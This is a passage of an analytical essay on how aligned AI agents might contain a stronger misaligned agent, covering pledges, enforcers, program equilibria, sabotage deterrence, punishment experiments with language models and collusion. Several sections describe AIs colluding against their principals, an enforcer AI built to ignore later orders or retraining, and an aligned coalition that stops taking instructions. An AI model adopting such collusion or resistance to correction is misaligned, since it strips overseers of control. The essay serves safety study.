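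Deposits don't work as well on agents that share an objective. If C forfeits its deposit to A, C loses nothing it cares about, because A will spend the money on the same goals. For the penalty to matter to C, the outside party would have to destroy the deposit or give it to a cause none of the agents value, which would waste money the agents' principals could have used.

A quorum pledge addresses a different risk, that of acting alone. Kalai and colleagues describe a property sale in which the buyer and seller can each sign any contract in the estate agent's office, but a contract takes effect only if both sign it. Similarly, A, B and C could sign a pledge to act against D that takes effect only when all three have signed. An agent that signs gets 8 if the others sign too and 0 if they don't. Without the pledge, each agent needed more than a one-in-five chance that the others would join,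 or more than three in five if D could retaliate. With the pledge, there is no minimum, as long as D can't punish agents just for signing.

The quorum should depend on the defector's strength. Any two agents are enough against a D of strength 6, so if the pledge needs two signatures, each agent would like the other two to sign. Requiring all three signatures solves this only if the pledge also forbids A and B to act without C. Otherwise C can refuse, knowing that A and B would still gain by going ahead. Forbidding them to act is a strange rule for agents that want D contained. A high quorum also makes it easier for D to block action, since D has to win over only one agent.

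Quorums can also evolve without a written agreement. Software agents can put theirs in writing, but they still have to choose the same text. If A signs a pledge to act after D has stolen 50 hours of computing time and B signs one that sets the threshold at 100, neither pledge takes effect. Kalai and colleagues think that non-binding conversation would usually be enough for the agents to settle on one contract. Getting them to act once they have all signed is harder.

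### A jointly built enforcer

The agents could build another agent to enforce their commitment. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs help design Consensus-1, a new AI whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. In the later scenario with Elara-3, the three rival AIs also design Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty and, secretly, their own division of space.

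Most of the difficulty in that story comes from hardware. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until the first ones arrive, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power useful for AI and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining processors. Intelligence agencies track undeclared computing power and hope they have kept it below 5 per cent of the total.

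A, B and C could do something similar by pooling their hardware in one enforcer with a power of 12. D could then no longer win by persuading a member to leave. The enforcer might also be more reliable than the coalition. If it were as dependable as each of the three agents, it would hold to its goals 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 73 per cent for a coalition that needs all three. But an enforcer that failed would be a misaligned agent stronger than D, whereas a failed coalition would leave D free.

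Even the superhuman designers in the scenario are only fairly confident that they gave Consensus-1 the goals they intended. An enforcer that ignores later orders is hard for D to subvert, but for the same reason people can't correct it if the designers made a mistake. Giving the principals a way to switch it off would reduce that danger, though D could then try to deceive or threaten the principals.

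### Programs that read one another's code

Software agents, unlike people, can also show one another the programs that will make their decisions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action for its player. The submitted programs are a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

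Suppose A and B are self-interested and must each decide whether to patrol a shared network for signs of D. Each patrol gives both agents 3 and takes 4 from the agent that carries it out. If both patrol, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by not patrolling whatever the other does, so without some form of commitment neither patrols.

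Each agent now submits one of three programs. "Always" patrols and "Never" doesn't. "Match" patrols only if the other program's text is identical to its own. The table gives A's payoff.

| A's program | B submits Match | B submits Always | B submits Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Never | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If both submit Match, both patrol and get 2. An agent that switched to another program would get 0 or −1, so this is an equilibrium. Submitting Match is also never worse than submitting Never. But if both submit Never, neither can gain by switching alone, so the agents can still end up with no patrols.

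Match works because it conditions on the other program's text, not on the action that program will take. Conditions on actions can contradict each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy.

Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each player that submits something else. If one player deviates, all the others punish it. An agreement can hold if it gives each player at least its threat point, the most it could secure if all the others tried to hold it down. A player's threat point depends on its power. A, B and C can hold down a D with power 10, so they could sustain an agreement that gives it nothing, but a D with power 13 could demand at least what it would win by force. The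 punishments are designed for a lone deviator, so if A and B both submit something else, C's program punishes only the one that comes first in its list.

The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers any two-player game in which each player has a finite number of options. Each such game has a set of commitment devices that can produce, in equilibrium, any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least their threat point. Either player can decline to use a device and play the game in the ordinary way. The theorem includes outcomes that depend on a shared lottery, which Tennenholtz's result leaves out. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, Tennenholtz's method gives the two players at most 3⅛ each if they are treated equally, while a shared lottery gives them 5 each.

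Neither player controls the lottery. Each submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the device adds the two and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random, so is the result. Kalai and colleagues say their technique extends to more players. A, B and C could use such a lottery against a D of 6, when one of them should stay at home. Each would secretly submit 0, 1 or 2, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 3 would decide which of them stays at home. Each agent would get 8 two thirds of the time and 10 one third of the time, averaging about 8.7.

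### Checking which program is running

Match can easily fail to recognize an agent with the same policy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents with the same policy will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Aligned agents from different developers would fail to cooperate for the same reason.

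*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more robust program called DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Although each copy's choice depends on the other's, two copies of DupocBot will both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough. DupocBot can also cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, and no opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates without a valid proof.

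Agents could also simulate one another. To avoid an endless loop, a program can cooperate without checking with some small probability ε and otherwise run the other program to see what it does. This works for two players. With three, each simulation runs two more unless it cooperates without checking, so it starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls "a hydra of simulations". A, B and C could keep the expected number finite only if each cooperated without checking more than half the time.

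All of this assumes that the agents can see the programs. Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency, in which each program has only approximate information about its opponent. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this partly as a warning, since misaligned agents could use the same information to collude.

Seeing a program doesn't prove that it is the one in use. D could publish a harmless program and run another, and so could a member of the coalition that D had bribed. Economists have disagreed about whether hidden commitments matter, and Kalai and colleagues cite one finding that they can't really change the outcome and another that they have large effects under a stricter definition of equilibrium. Chips could help by reporting a signed fingerprint of the software they run, as long as D couldn't tamper with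 the chips.

Language models add a further difficulty, because nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights what it will do in a crisis. A study cited in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) found that language models playing games with visible code both cooperated and deceived. Putting the commitment in a short ordinary program outside the model would be safer, because each agent could check the whole program. For example, A, B and C could each have such a program control D's access to their systems and withdraw that access when a shared log shows more than 100 stolen hours.

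### Commitments that collide or misfire

An agent that commits itself first can force the others to adapt, so each has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one can win by throwing away the steering wheel in view of the other. If both do so at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of which demands are fair, so when they meet, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

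The same thing could happen inside the coalition. Suppose defeating D would free its 10 units of hardware, and B and C serve different principals. If each commits to staying out unless its own principal gets 6 units, no division can satisfy both, and the coalition fails to stop D. Agents that share an objective have no reason to make such demands, but they could still commit to incompatible plans.

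*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) replies that superintelligent agents don't need to rush, because they can think for as long as they like if they don't look at each other's commitments before settling their own. They can also choose penalties that keep the losses from a minor conflict small. In the essay's example, two sides each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each then destroys a little of the other's share, and both end up with 47 per cent. The author later found a possible flaw. An agent might do better to make an exception for opponents that had issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Issuing ultimatums would then benefit those opponents, and the race could start again.

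Another remedy is to agree in advance on how to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on program games focused on equilibria and neglected cases where players fail to coordinate on one. According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the paper gives conditions under which agents would choose a remedy that leaves none of them worse off than if they had given in completely. But the agenda also warns that an agent that commits too late might lose the chance to use such a remedy, so the timing problem may remain.

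D can make commitments too. It could arrange for a weapon to go off automatically if anyone shuts it down, which would give aligned agents good reason to leave it alone. So far, D's inability to bind itself has protected the weaker agents, but it could also make itself a more believable partner. In the scenario that includes Elara-3, Agent-4 merges with Deep-1 (the forerunner of Deep-2) into one system with hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can betray the other. If D merged with C in this way, C would have much less reason to fear that D would expel it later.

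An automatic response will also eventually go off by mistake, because even rare false alarms add up. Some actions are also hard to classify. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus, a Meta AI system for a version of Diplomacy without messages, moved into another player's home territory early on. A human opponent said that players would often see this as an act of war. A fixed rule would have to treat every such move as an attack or let them all pass. The agents could limit the damage from mistakes by automating only a response that is easy to reverse, such as suspending D's access for an hour, and deciding separately whether to shut D down permanently. But if D can do what it wants within the hour, or persuade one of the agents to lift the suspension, the milder response won't deter it.

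### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States face a similar problem when one of them tries to build an AI that would dominate the rest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it was finished, and that this prospect should deter anyone from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

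The threat of sabotage does not depend on a treaty or an enforcer, because carrying it out should still be worthwhile when a rival is about to build a superintelligence. The threatening state would be in danger whether the rival controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless think that states should work to keep the arrangement stable. Each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, letting AI inspectors check them without revealing secrets, and creating off-switches that several states control together.

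Critics doubt that the threat is clear or credible enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts the description of how states would behave but objects that the red lines are vague and hard to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project, and expects each side's calculations to be volatile because the stakes and uncertainty are so great. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would have more trouble observing one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also doubts the proposal.

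These objections can change whether sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose a rival's success or loss of control would do a state 100 units of harm, and sabotage would do it 25, including any retaliation. If sabotage is sure to stop the project, it is worthwhile when the chance of either outcome is above one in four. If the rival can rebuild, so that sabotage removes only half the danger, the chance must be above one in two. A state that can't tell whether the chance is 20 or 60 per cent doesn't know whether to act, which leaves its rival unsure whether to believe the threat.

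Secrecy also makes a threat of sabotage less credible. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attacker can corrupt one and have it look like an ordinary failure. But a state that sabotages in secret doesn't show anyone that it is willing to do so, and if it reveals its methods in advance, its rival can defend against them.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving an international organisation and every participating country the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. This would make the threat harder to block, because no single member could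 prevent the others from acting, but it would also let any one of them halt a project by mistake.

States have a great advantage over A, B and C because they can act before the dominant AI exists, while they are still a match for the country building it. The aligned agents face a D that is already twice as strong as any of them. Acting earlier would make D easier to contain, but the agents would have less evidence that it needed containing.

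## Third-party punishment and who bears its cost

A, B and C may have no pledge, deposit or enforcer in place when D first offends. Suppose D steals computing time from B alone. B can't beat D by itself, and helping B would lower A's and C's payoffs by 2 each. D gets away with the theft unless A and C will accept that loss to punish a theft that didn't harm them.

### Revenge, self-defence and bystanders

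If B locks D out during the theft, B is defending itself, because this limits its own loss. If B penalises D afterwards, B is taking revenge. If C penalises D for stealing from B, that is third-party punishment, because the theft did not harm C.

Revenge can benefit the avenger even when it recovers nothing. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models owners who defend a resource against intruders. If owners differ in how readily they fight, and intruders can tell them apart, evolution favours intruders that avoid the fierce owners, which in turn favours fiercer owners. This feedback can protect property even when fighting does little or nothing to stop a theft, in which case the fighting is punishment. B may therefore gain from a reputation for retaliating, but a reputation for avenging one's own losses gives C no reason to act for B.

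C may also hope that A will punish D. This is second-order free-riding. Unlike an ordinary free-rider, a second-order free-rider follows the rules, but it benefits from the order that punishment secures while leaving the punishing to others. Against a D of 6, for example, a self-interested C would leave the punishing to A and B. They could penalise C for staying out, but that would use up their resources too, and each would rather the other did it.

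People sometimes give up something of their own to punish someone who has wronged a stranger. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). One player had 100 points and could give some to a second player, who had none. A third player, the observer, had 50 points and could spend them to penalise the first, who lost three points for each one spent. Almost two thirds of observers punished players who gave away less than half, and they punished more heavily the less the player gave. In another game, up to about 60 per cent of observers punished players who exploited a cooperative partner. Players who had been wronged themselves punished much more heavily than observers did.

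The observers gained nothing by punishing, so the experiment is good evidence that some people care about offences against others, but the offender couldn't retaliate. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, also notes that punishment by bystanders doesn't always raise the average level of cooperation.

### A signal, a quorum and a shared cost

It is hard to see how a willingness to punish free-riders could have evolved, because a lone punisher in a group of them has to punish them all by itself while everyone else shares the benefit. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that earlier models overstated the problem because their punishers acted alone and unconditionally. Real people gossip first, and they punish together once most of the group thinks it justified.

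In the model, individuals form groups of 18 at random, and a group lasts 25 rounds on average. The first round has three stages:

1. Members who are willing to punish pay to send a signal that says so.
2. Everyone chooses whether to cooperate. If the number of signals reaches a quorum, the punishers cooperate. If it doesn't, they free-ride like everyone else.
3. If there is a quorum, the punishers together penalise each member who failed to cooperate.

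Later rounds have no signals. Members who don't punish free-ride at first, but they cooperate once punishers have penalised them. A member who should cooperate fails to do so 10% of the time.

When m punishers act against one offender, each loses k/m^a, where k is what a lone punisher would lose and a sets how fast each punisher's loss falls as m grows. With a = 2, six punishers lose k/36 each and k/6 together. With a = 1, the total would be k however many took part. Boyd and colleagues use a = 2 because an offender facing many opponents is unlikely to hurt any of them.

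Sending the signal has to reduce the sender's own payoff. Otherwise, a member could signal to help reach the quorum and then leave the punishing to the others.

### Why punishers gain only at the quorum

The benchmark values here are in units of what a member gives up to cooperate once. Each act of cooperation produces a benefit of either 2 or 4, which all 18 members share equally. A member loses 1.5 by sending the signal, an offender loses 1.5 each time the group punishes it, and k is also 1.5.

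For a benefit of 4 and a quorum of four, the table compares a punisher's total payoff with what it would get in the same group if it stopped being a punisher. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table leaves out mistakes and uses exactly 25 rounds.

| Punishers in the group | Gain from being one of them |
|---|---|
| Three or fewer | −1.5 |
| Exactly four | +69 |
| Five | −1.6 |

With three punishers or fewer, each gives up some of its payoff to send a signal that achieves nothing. With five, any one of them could stop punishing and the other four would still keep the group cooperating. Every punisher is pivotal only when there are exactly four, because if one dropped out, nobody would cooperate for the next 24 rounds.

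This also limits second-order free-riding. When punishers are common, more groups have more of them than they need, so members who leave the punishing to others do better. As punishers become scarcer, a larger share of them are needed for their group to reach the quorum, and punishing becomes advantageous again. The population can settle at a stable mixture in which both types do equally well on average. Boyd and colleagues also add members who cooperate as soon as they see a quorum but never punish. These members replace the ordinary free-riders, while the share of punishers stays about the same.

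A stable mixture is not guaranteed, however. When cooperation produces a benefit of only 2, punishers die out if the quorum is three or fewer, because punishing lowers each punisher's payoff too much when there are so few of them.

The same logic applies to both versions of the running example. Against a D of 10, A, B and C are each needed, like the four punishers in a group with a quorum of four. Against a D of 6, no single one of them is needed, as with the five punishers.

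### Why rare punishers need company

A mixture of punishers and non-punishers can last once it exists, but it is hard to start. Suppose one individual in 100 is a punisher and groups form at random. With a quorum of four, a punisher needs exactly three others among its 17 companions, which happens in about one group in 1,700. The punisher gains 69 when this happens, so its expected gain is about 0.04 per group, while signalling lowers its payoff by 1.5 every time. In this simplified version, punishers start to spread only when they make up roughly 4 per cent of the population.

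Rare punishers can overcome this problem through assortment, which means that individuals meet others of their own type more often than chance would predict, as relatives do when they live together. Boyd and colleagues use a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. If each companion of a rare punisher then has an independent 7 per cent chance of also being a punisher, the chance that exactly three of them are punishers rises to about 8 per cent. This makes the expected gain 5.8, well above the expected losses in other groups.

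In the full model with this much assortment, rare punishers spread if the benefit of cooperation is 4 and the quorum is between two and four, but not if the benefit is 2. The result also holds in groups of 72, and for lower relatedness if cooperation is somewhat more valuable. Nothing in the model raises the quorum over time, but a quorum of four out of 18 already secures about two thirds of the gains from the highest quorums.

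### When the target can hit back

These punishers face opponents no stronger than themselves. D has a power of 10, at least twice that of A (3), B (4) or C (5). Whether punishing as a group still keeps the punishers' losses small depends on how many opponents D can hurt at once.

Suppose m agents, each with a power of 4, move against D, which has a power of 10. Under the ratio rule without synergy, D's chance of winning is 10/(4m + 10). If D wins, it takes 10 in retaliation, either from one opponent or from each of them. The last two columns give the group's total expected loss.

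| Punishers | Chance that D wins | D can hit one opponent | D can hit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 45% | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 29% | 2.9 | 17.6 |
| 18 | 12% | 1.2 | 22.0 |

If D can hit only one opponent, the group's total loss falls as more agents join, much as in the model with a = 2. If D can hit them all, each agent is still safer in a larger group, but the total loss triples. An ape can bite only one rival at a time, whereas a program can attack many systems at once, so the last column may describe D better. Boyd and colleagues found that even with a = 1, where the total stays constant, punishers must be much more common before punishment becomes stable, and a rising total would make stability even harder to reach.

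Mild penalties are especially risky against a strong offender because they leave it able to retaliate. Most laboratory experiments don't allow retaliation. Guala reports that in the few that did, the targets retaliated against about a quarter of the penalties. The extra cooperation gained from punishment disappeared, and the groups' earnings were among the lowest in any experiment of this type. If A, B and C merely fined D, they could provoke it without weakening it. Cutting off some of D's access would at least reduce its ability to retaliate.

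Punishment can also fail when inequality is too great. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2020) summarises a model by Hare, Reeve and Blossey (2016) in which individuals either respect one another's possessions or raid them. Respect is stable when owners or others retaliate against raiders. But if the gap between those who have resources and those who want them passes a threshold, raiding replaces respect until the gap narrows.

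That gap is in possessions, not fighting strength, so we can't use the model to determine how strong D can be before punishment fails. It does suggest that a penalty has to outweigh what D stands to gain. An agent that has little and could take a lot is hard to deter, so excluding D from shared resources has a drawback if D can still raid them.

### Leaving it to the member with the lowest cost

When one punisher is enough, a group has to decide who it will be. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, tested whether people can do this without talking. They put 216 students in Zurich into groups of four and reshuffled the groups after each of 30 rounds. Each round, one randomly chosen member could steal 50 units from each of the other three, and any one of those three could then pay a fee to restore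 everybody's money. In the last 15 rounds, the thief also lost 60 units if a victim reclaimed the money.

The game had four versions. In two of them, the fee was lower than the 50 that the payer got back. In the other two it was higher, so whoever paid it lost money. In one version of each pair, all three victims faced the same fee, and in the other, one victim faced a lower fee than the other two.

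| Fees of the three victims | Thefts punished | Punished by exactly one victim | Chose to steal when thieves risked a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 55, 55 | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55, 65, 65 | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| 25, 25, 25 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25, 35, 35 | 81% | 66% | 21% |

In both pairs, the group with unequal fees punished more thefts, and more often did so without a second member paying needlessly, even though two of its three members had a higher fee than those in the equal group and the third had the same fee. Raising two members' fees made the group better at punishing because it singled out the third as the punisher. That member usually paid, even when it meant a net loss of 5.

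The thieves responded to this. If we apply the punishment rates in the table to the rounds with a fine, a thief gained about 58 units on average by stealing in the first version and lost about 20 in the last.

Aligned agents could use the same cue against a weak defector. If everyone knows that C would lose least by punishing, they may not need a rule or a message to decide that C should do it. But the experiment needed only one punisher, and there was one obvious candidate. Containing D takes at least two agents, so knowing who would lose least isn't enough to determine who should act. The students were also recovering their own money, so the experiment tested punishment by victims rather than bystanders.

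An arrangement of this kind always puts the burden on the same agent, whereas the reshuffling in the experiment spread it around. If C acts against every offender while A and B do nothing, C falls 2 further behind each time, and D knows which agent to bribe or disable first. A and B could compensate C for its work, but if they gave it too much captured hardware, C would outgrow them both and could expel them. Diekmann and Przepiorka suggest that central authority may have begun in roughly this way, with the strongest members becoming specialists in violence.

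### Whether costly punishment happens outside the laboratory

Guala accepts that people in experiments will pay to punish, and that this reveals something about their motives. But he objects to the further claim that such punishment sustains cooperation in ordinary life, which he thinks lacks field evidence. People in small societies do punish one another, but they seem to do it in ways that require almost no sacrifice from the punisher, such as gossip, ridicule and moving camp.

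His best numbers come from the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who recorded 171 episodes of punishment among Bushmen in Botswana. About 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers, which she defined broadly enough to include a damaged friendship. Only 2 per cent involved a physical confrontation, and none of these led to serious injury.

Guala also retells the story of Cephu, a hunter among the Mbuti of central Congo. The Mbuti hunt by driving animals into a long line of nets. Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others' nets and caught the first animal to flee. The group laughed at him, called a meeting and invited him to leave if he thought he was too important for them. He apologised, and they searched his family's huts and took all the meat. One of them brought him food that evening. No one gave up much to punish him, and the group got to eat the meat.

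Cephu gave in because his band of three or four families was too small to hunt well alone, but D may not need the others. A group gives up little when it ostracizes an offender who depends on it, so the success of ostracism among foragers is weak evidence that it would work against an agent that can look after itself.

Larger communities have designed rules that make punishment less of a burden on those who carry it out. Between 1200 and 1800, villages in Trentino, in northern Italy, adopted written charters to protect their common pastures. The charters appointed guards, who kept a third of every fine, so enforcing the rules could be profitable. They also made it hard for members to sell their rights and for outsiders to join, so the villagers could expect to keep dealing with one another for a long time. Fines on insiders were rare, either because they obeyed or because a scolding was enough.

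In *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues (2012) reply that Guala misread their theory, which doesn't require punishment to be very costly or carried out alone. They call punishment costly whenever the punisher loses more than it personally gains, because even a small net loss tempts people to leave punishing to others. They agree that in natural settings people usually impose the harsher penalties collectively, which is why Boyd and Bowles had worked with Gintis on the model with a quorum.

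They also dispute the field evidence. Among the Turkana, East African herders with no central government, the community decides whether a man was a coward in battle. If so, men of his own age beat him, even though they are not the ones his cowardice harmed. Punishing him takes time and effort and may spoil useful friendships. Among the Walbiri of Australia, the community chose the punisher and also appointed people to protect him from retaliation. But among the Aranda, also in Australia, elders sent young men to execute offenders, and in two recorded cases the offender's relatives thought the sentence unjust and killed the executioners.

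Boehm, in a comment published with Guala's article, reports that ethnographers had recorded capital punishment in 24 of 50 foraging societies. In six of a smaller sample of ten, the band got a close relative of the offender to do the killing. The relative could approach the offender while he slept, and the family was unlikely to avenge a killing by one of its own members. This made the execution safer for the band, but the relative lost a kinsman while everyone else benefited without giving anything up.

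The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both think that effective punishment is usually collective and that communities try to limit its burden. Guala argues persuasively that uncoordinated punishment by brave individuals is a poor foundation for order. But the Aranda cases show that even an officially approved punisher can be killed when the offender has powerful friends. A strong defector is more like those offenders than like Cephu. A coalition trying to contain one would therefore do well to copy the Walbiri and plan how to protect its punishers when it plans the punishment.

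### How language models use penalties

AI agents might not share the human readiness to punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that economists had run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each agent earned the most by keeping all its tokens, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything.

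Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish one another. Agents in the second group received another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The instructions didn't tell the agents what to aim for. The table gives results for five of the nine model versions, with figures from the human experiment for comparison.

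| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Every model used rewards more than punishments, while people did the opposite. Llama cooperated as well as people did and almost never punished anyone. The models trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperated less. For example, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, and one of its explanations included the line "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

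It makes sense for agents that already cooperate to prefer rewards to punishment, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment destroys four in total. The same preference could be disastrous against D. Rewarding D for good behaviour means giving it at least what it could gain by theft, which amounts to tribute and would make D stronger.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that agents contributed less when they could punish each other. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a similar game, using versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In one condition, agents could anonymously pay a token to take three from another member. This option lowered last-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas among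 people it raises them by about 12 tokens out of 20.

In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents punished the wrong members, giving more punishment to those who contributed more. At 1.5 billion, each extra token a member contributed brought it roughly 0.6 more units of punishment. Contribution and punishment were almost unrelated at 0.5 and 3 billion, and at 32 billion low contributors received more punishment instead.

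People sometimes punish generous members too, and one explanation is that free-riders are retaliating against those who punished them. The Qwen agents weren't retaliating. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, high contributors already received more punishment in the first round, before anyone had a punishment to retaliate for. Teo thinks the agents simply punished the most conspicuous contributor. In a coalition trying to contain a defector, that could be the member doing most of the work.

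Teo treats the mistargeted punishment as a secondary result that needs replication, because it changed with the model's size and the wording of the instructions. The software also counted any reply it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than reported. Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran two of their nine model versions, including o3-mini at high effort, only once each. The results don't predict what current agents would do, but they show that cooperating well and punishing well are separate abilities.

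### What evolved dispositions imply for trained agents

Software largely avoids the difficulty that rare punishers face in nature. A developer can give every copy of a model the disposition to punish at once, so the first group of 18 could already contain a quorum. Copies of one model also meet each other often, which produces far more assortment than kinship does among foragers. Explanations of human punishment that depend on how the trait first spread therefore have little bearing on whether AI agents could have it.

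The disposition to punish may be harder to maintain, because companies will copy agents that do well and retire those that don't, and an agent that uses its principal's resources on other people's problems may look like a poor product. Boyd and colleagues' arithmetic then applies to AI agents as much as to human foragers: punishers do as well as non-punishers only if they are pivotal often enough to make up for the times when they aren't. Spare members protect a coalition against bribery, but they also make each member pivotal less often. Developers who want spare members would have to reward the agents that serve or require all agents to take turns.

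Human anger is a poor guide to how a trained model will behave. People seem to punish partly from an impulsive reaction to injustice and partly because they enjoy it, so their threats can be credible even when punishing restores nothing. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about such feelings, but GPT-4o almost never punished, and the Qwen agents showed no sign of holding a grudge. That may be an advantage, since grudges lead to feuds. But developers then can't count on indignation to make an agent punish after the harm is done, and would need something like the engineered pledges that bind agents in advance.

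Aligned agents may not need to enjoy punishing. If A, B and C share an objective, each is already willing to bear its share of the losses from punishing D, whoever D harmed. They need the judgement to act only when enough others will join, to choose the right target, and to stop when the danger is over. Training an agent to enjoy punishing would teach it none of this, and could make it dangerous when it blamed the wrong party.

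Developers can test for that judgement directly. Every agent had the same resources in the experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Teo. A closer test of containment would give one agent twice the resources of any other, let it retaliate, and have it rob one member while the others watched.

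## Misaligned coalitions under the same conditions

Training agents to watch one another, agree on a response and carry it out together also teaches them how to act together against people. Hendrycks raised this danger when he proposed his Leviathan. Misaligned agents could unite by using the same channels and pledges as A, B and C, or an aligned coalition could defeat D and then stop taking instructions.

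Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests of the people they serve. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from miscoordination and conflict, in which agents fail to cooperate even though people want them to.

A little collusion could reverse the result in the running example. Suppose a second misaligned agent, G, has a power of 3. D and G together have 13, enough to beat the 12 of A, B and C. D could expel G afterwards, so a farsighted G should be wary, but its choice also depends on what A, B and C plan to do with it. If they plan to shut G down too, it loses nothing by siding with D, so a coalition that threatens every misaligned agent equally may drive them together. If they offer G a supervised existence worth 3 to it, and D promises 9, G should side with D only if it thinks the chance that D will keep its promise is above one in three.

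### Drexler's case that developers can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can prevent collusion even among AIs far more capable than people, and he restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He focuses mainly on systems that answer questions and draw up plans. If people could trust the answers, they could use these systems to work on AI safety. The usual objection is that AIs assigned to check one another would collude instead.

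Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column of the table adds how the conditions that make collusion harder would affect A, B and C.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Effect of the harder setting on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents have to take part | Many have to take part | More members to bring together |
| It works without some of them | It fails unless all join | D has to win over only one |
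| The agents are similar | They have different histories and opposing roles | Members are less predictable to one another, but their evidence is more independent |
| They can communicate freely | Information flows through a few narrow channels | They can't easily share evidence or agree when to act |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe | They can't punish a member that stays out |
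| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation | They can't be sure that the others are ready |

Almost everything that would stop misaligned agents from conspiring would also make it harder for aligned agents to contain D. Diversity among the agents is the main exception, because it makes conspiracy harder and also makes the agents better witnesses against D.

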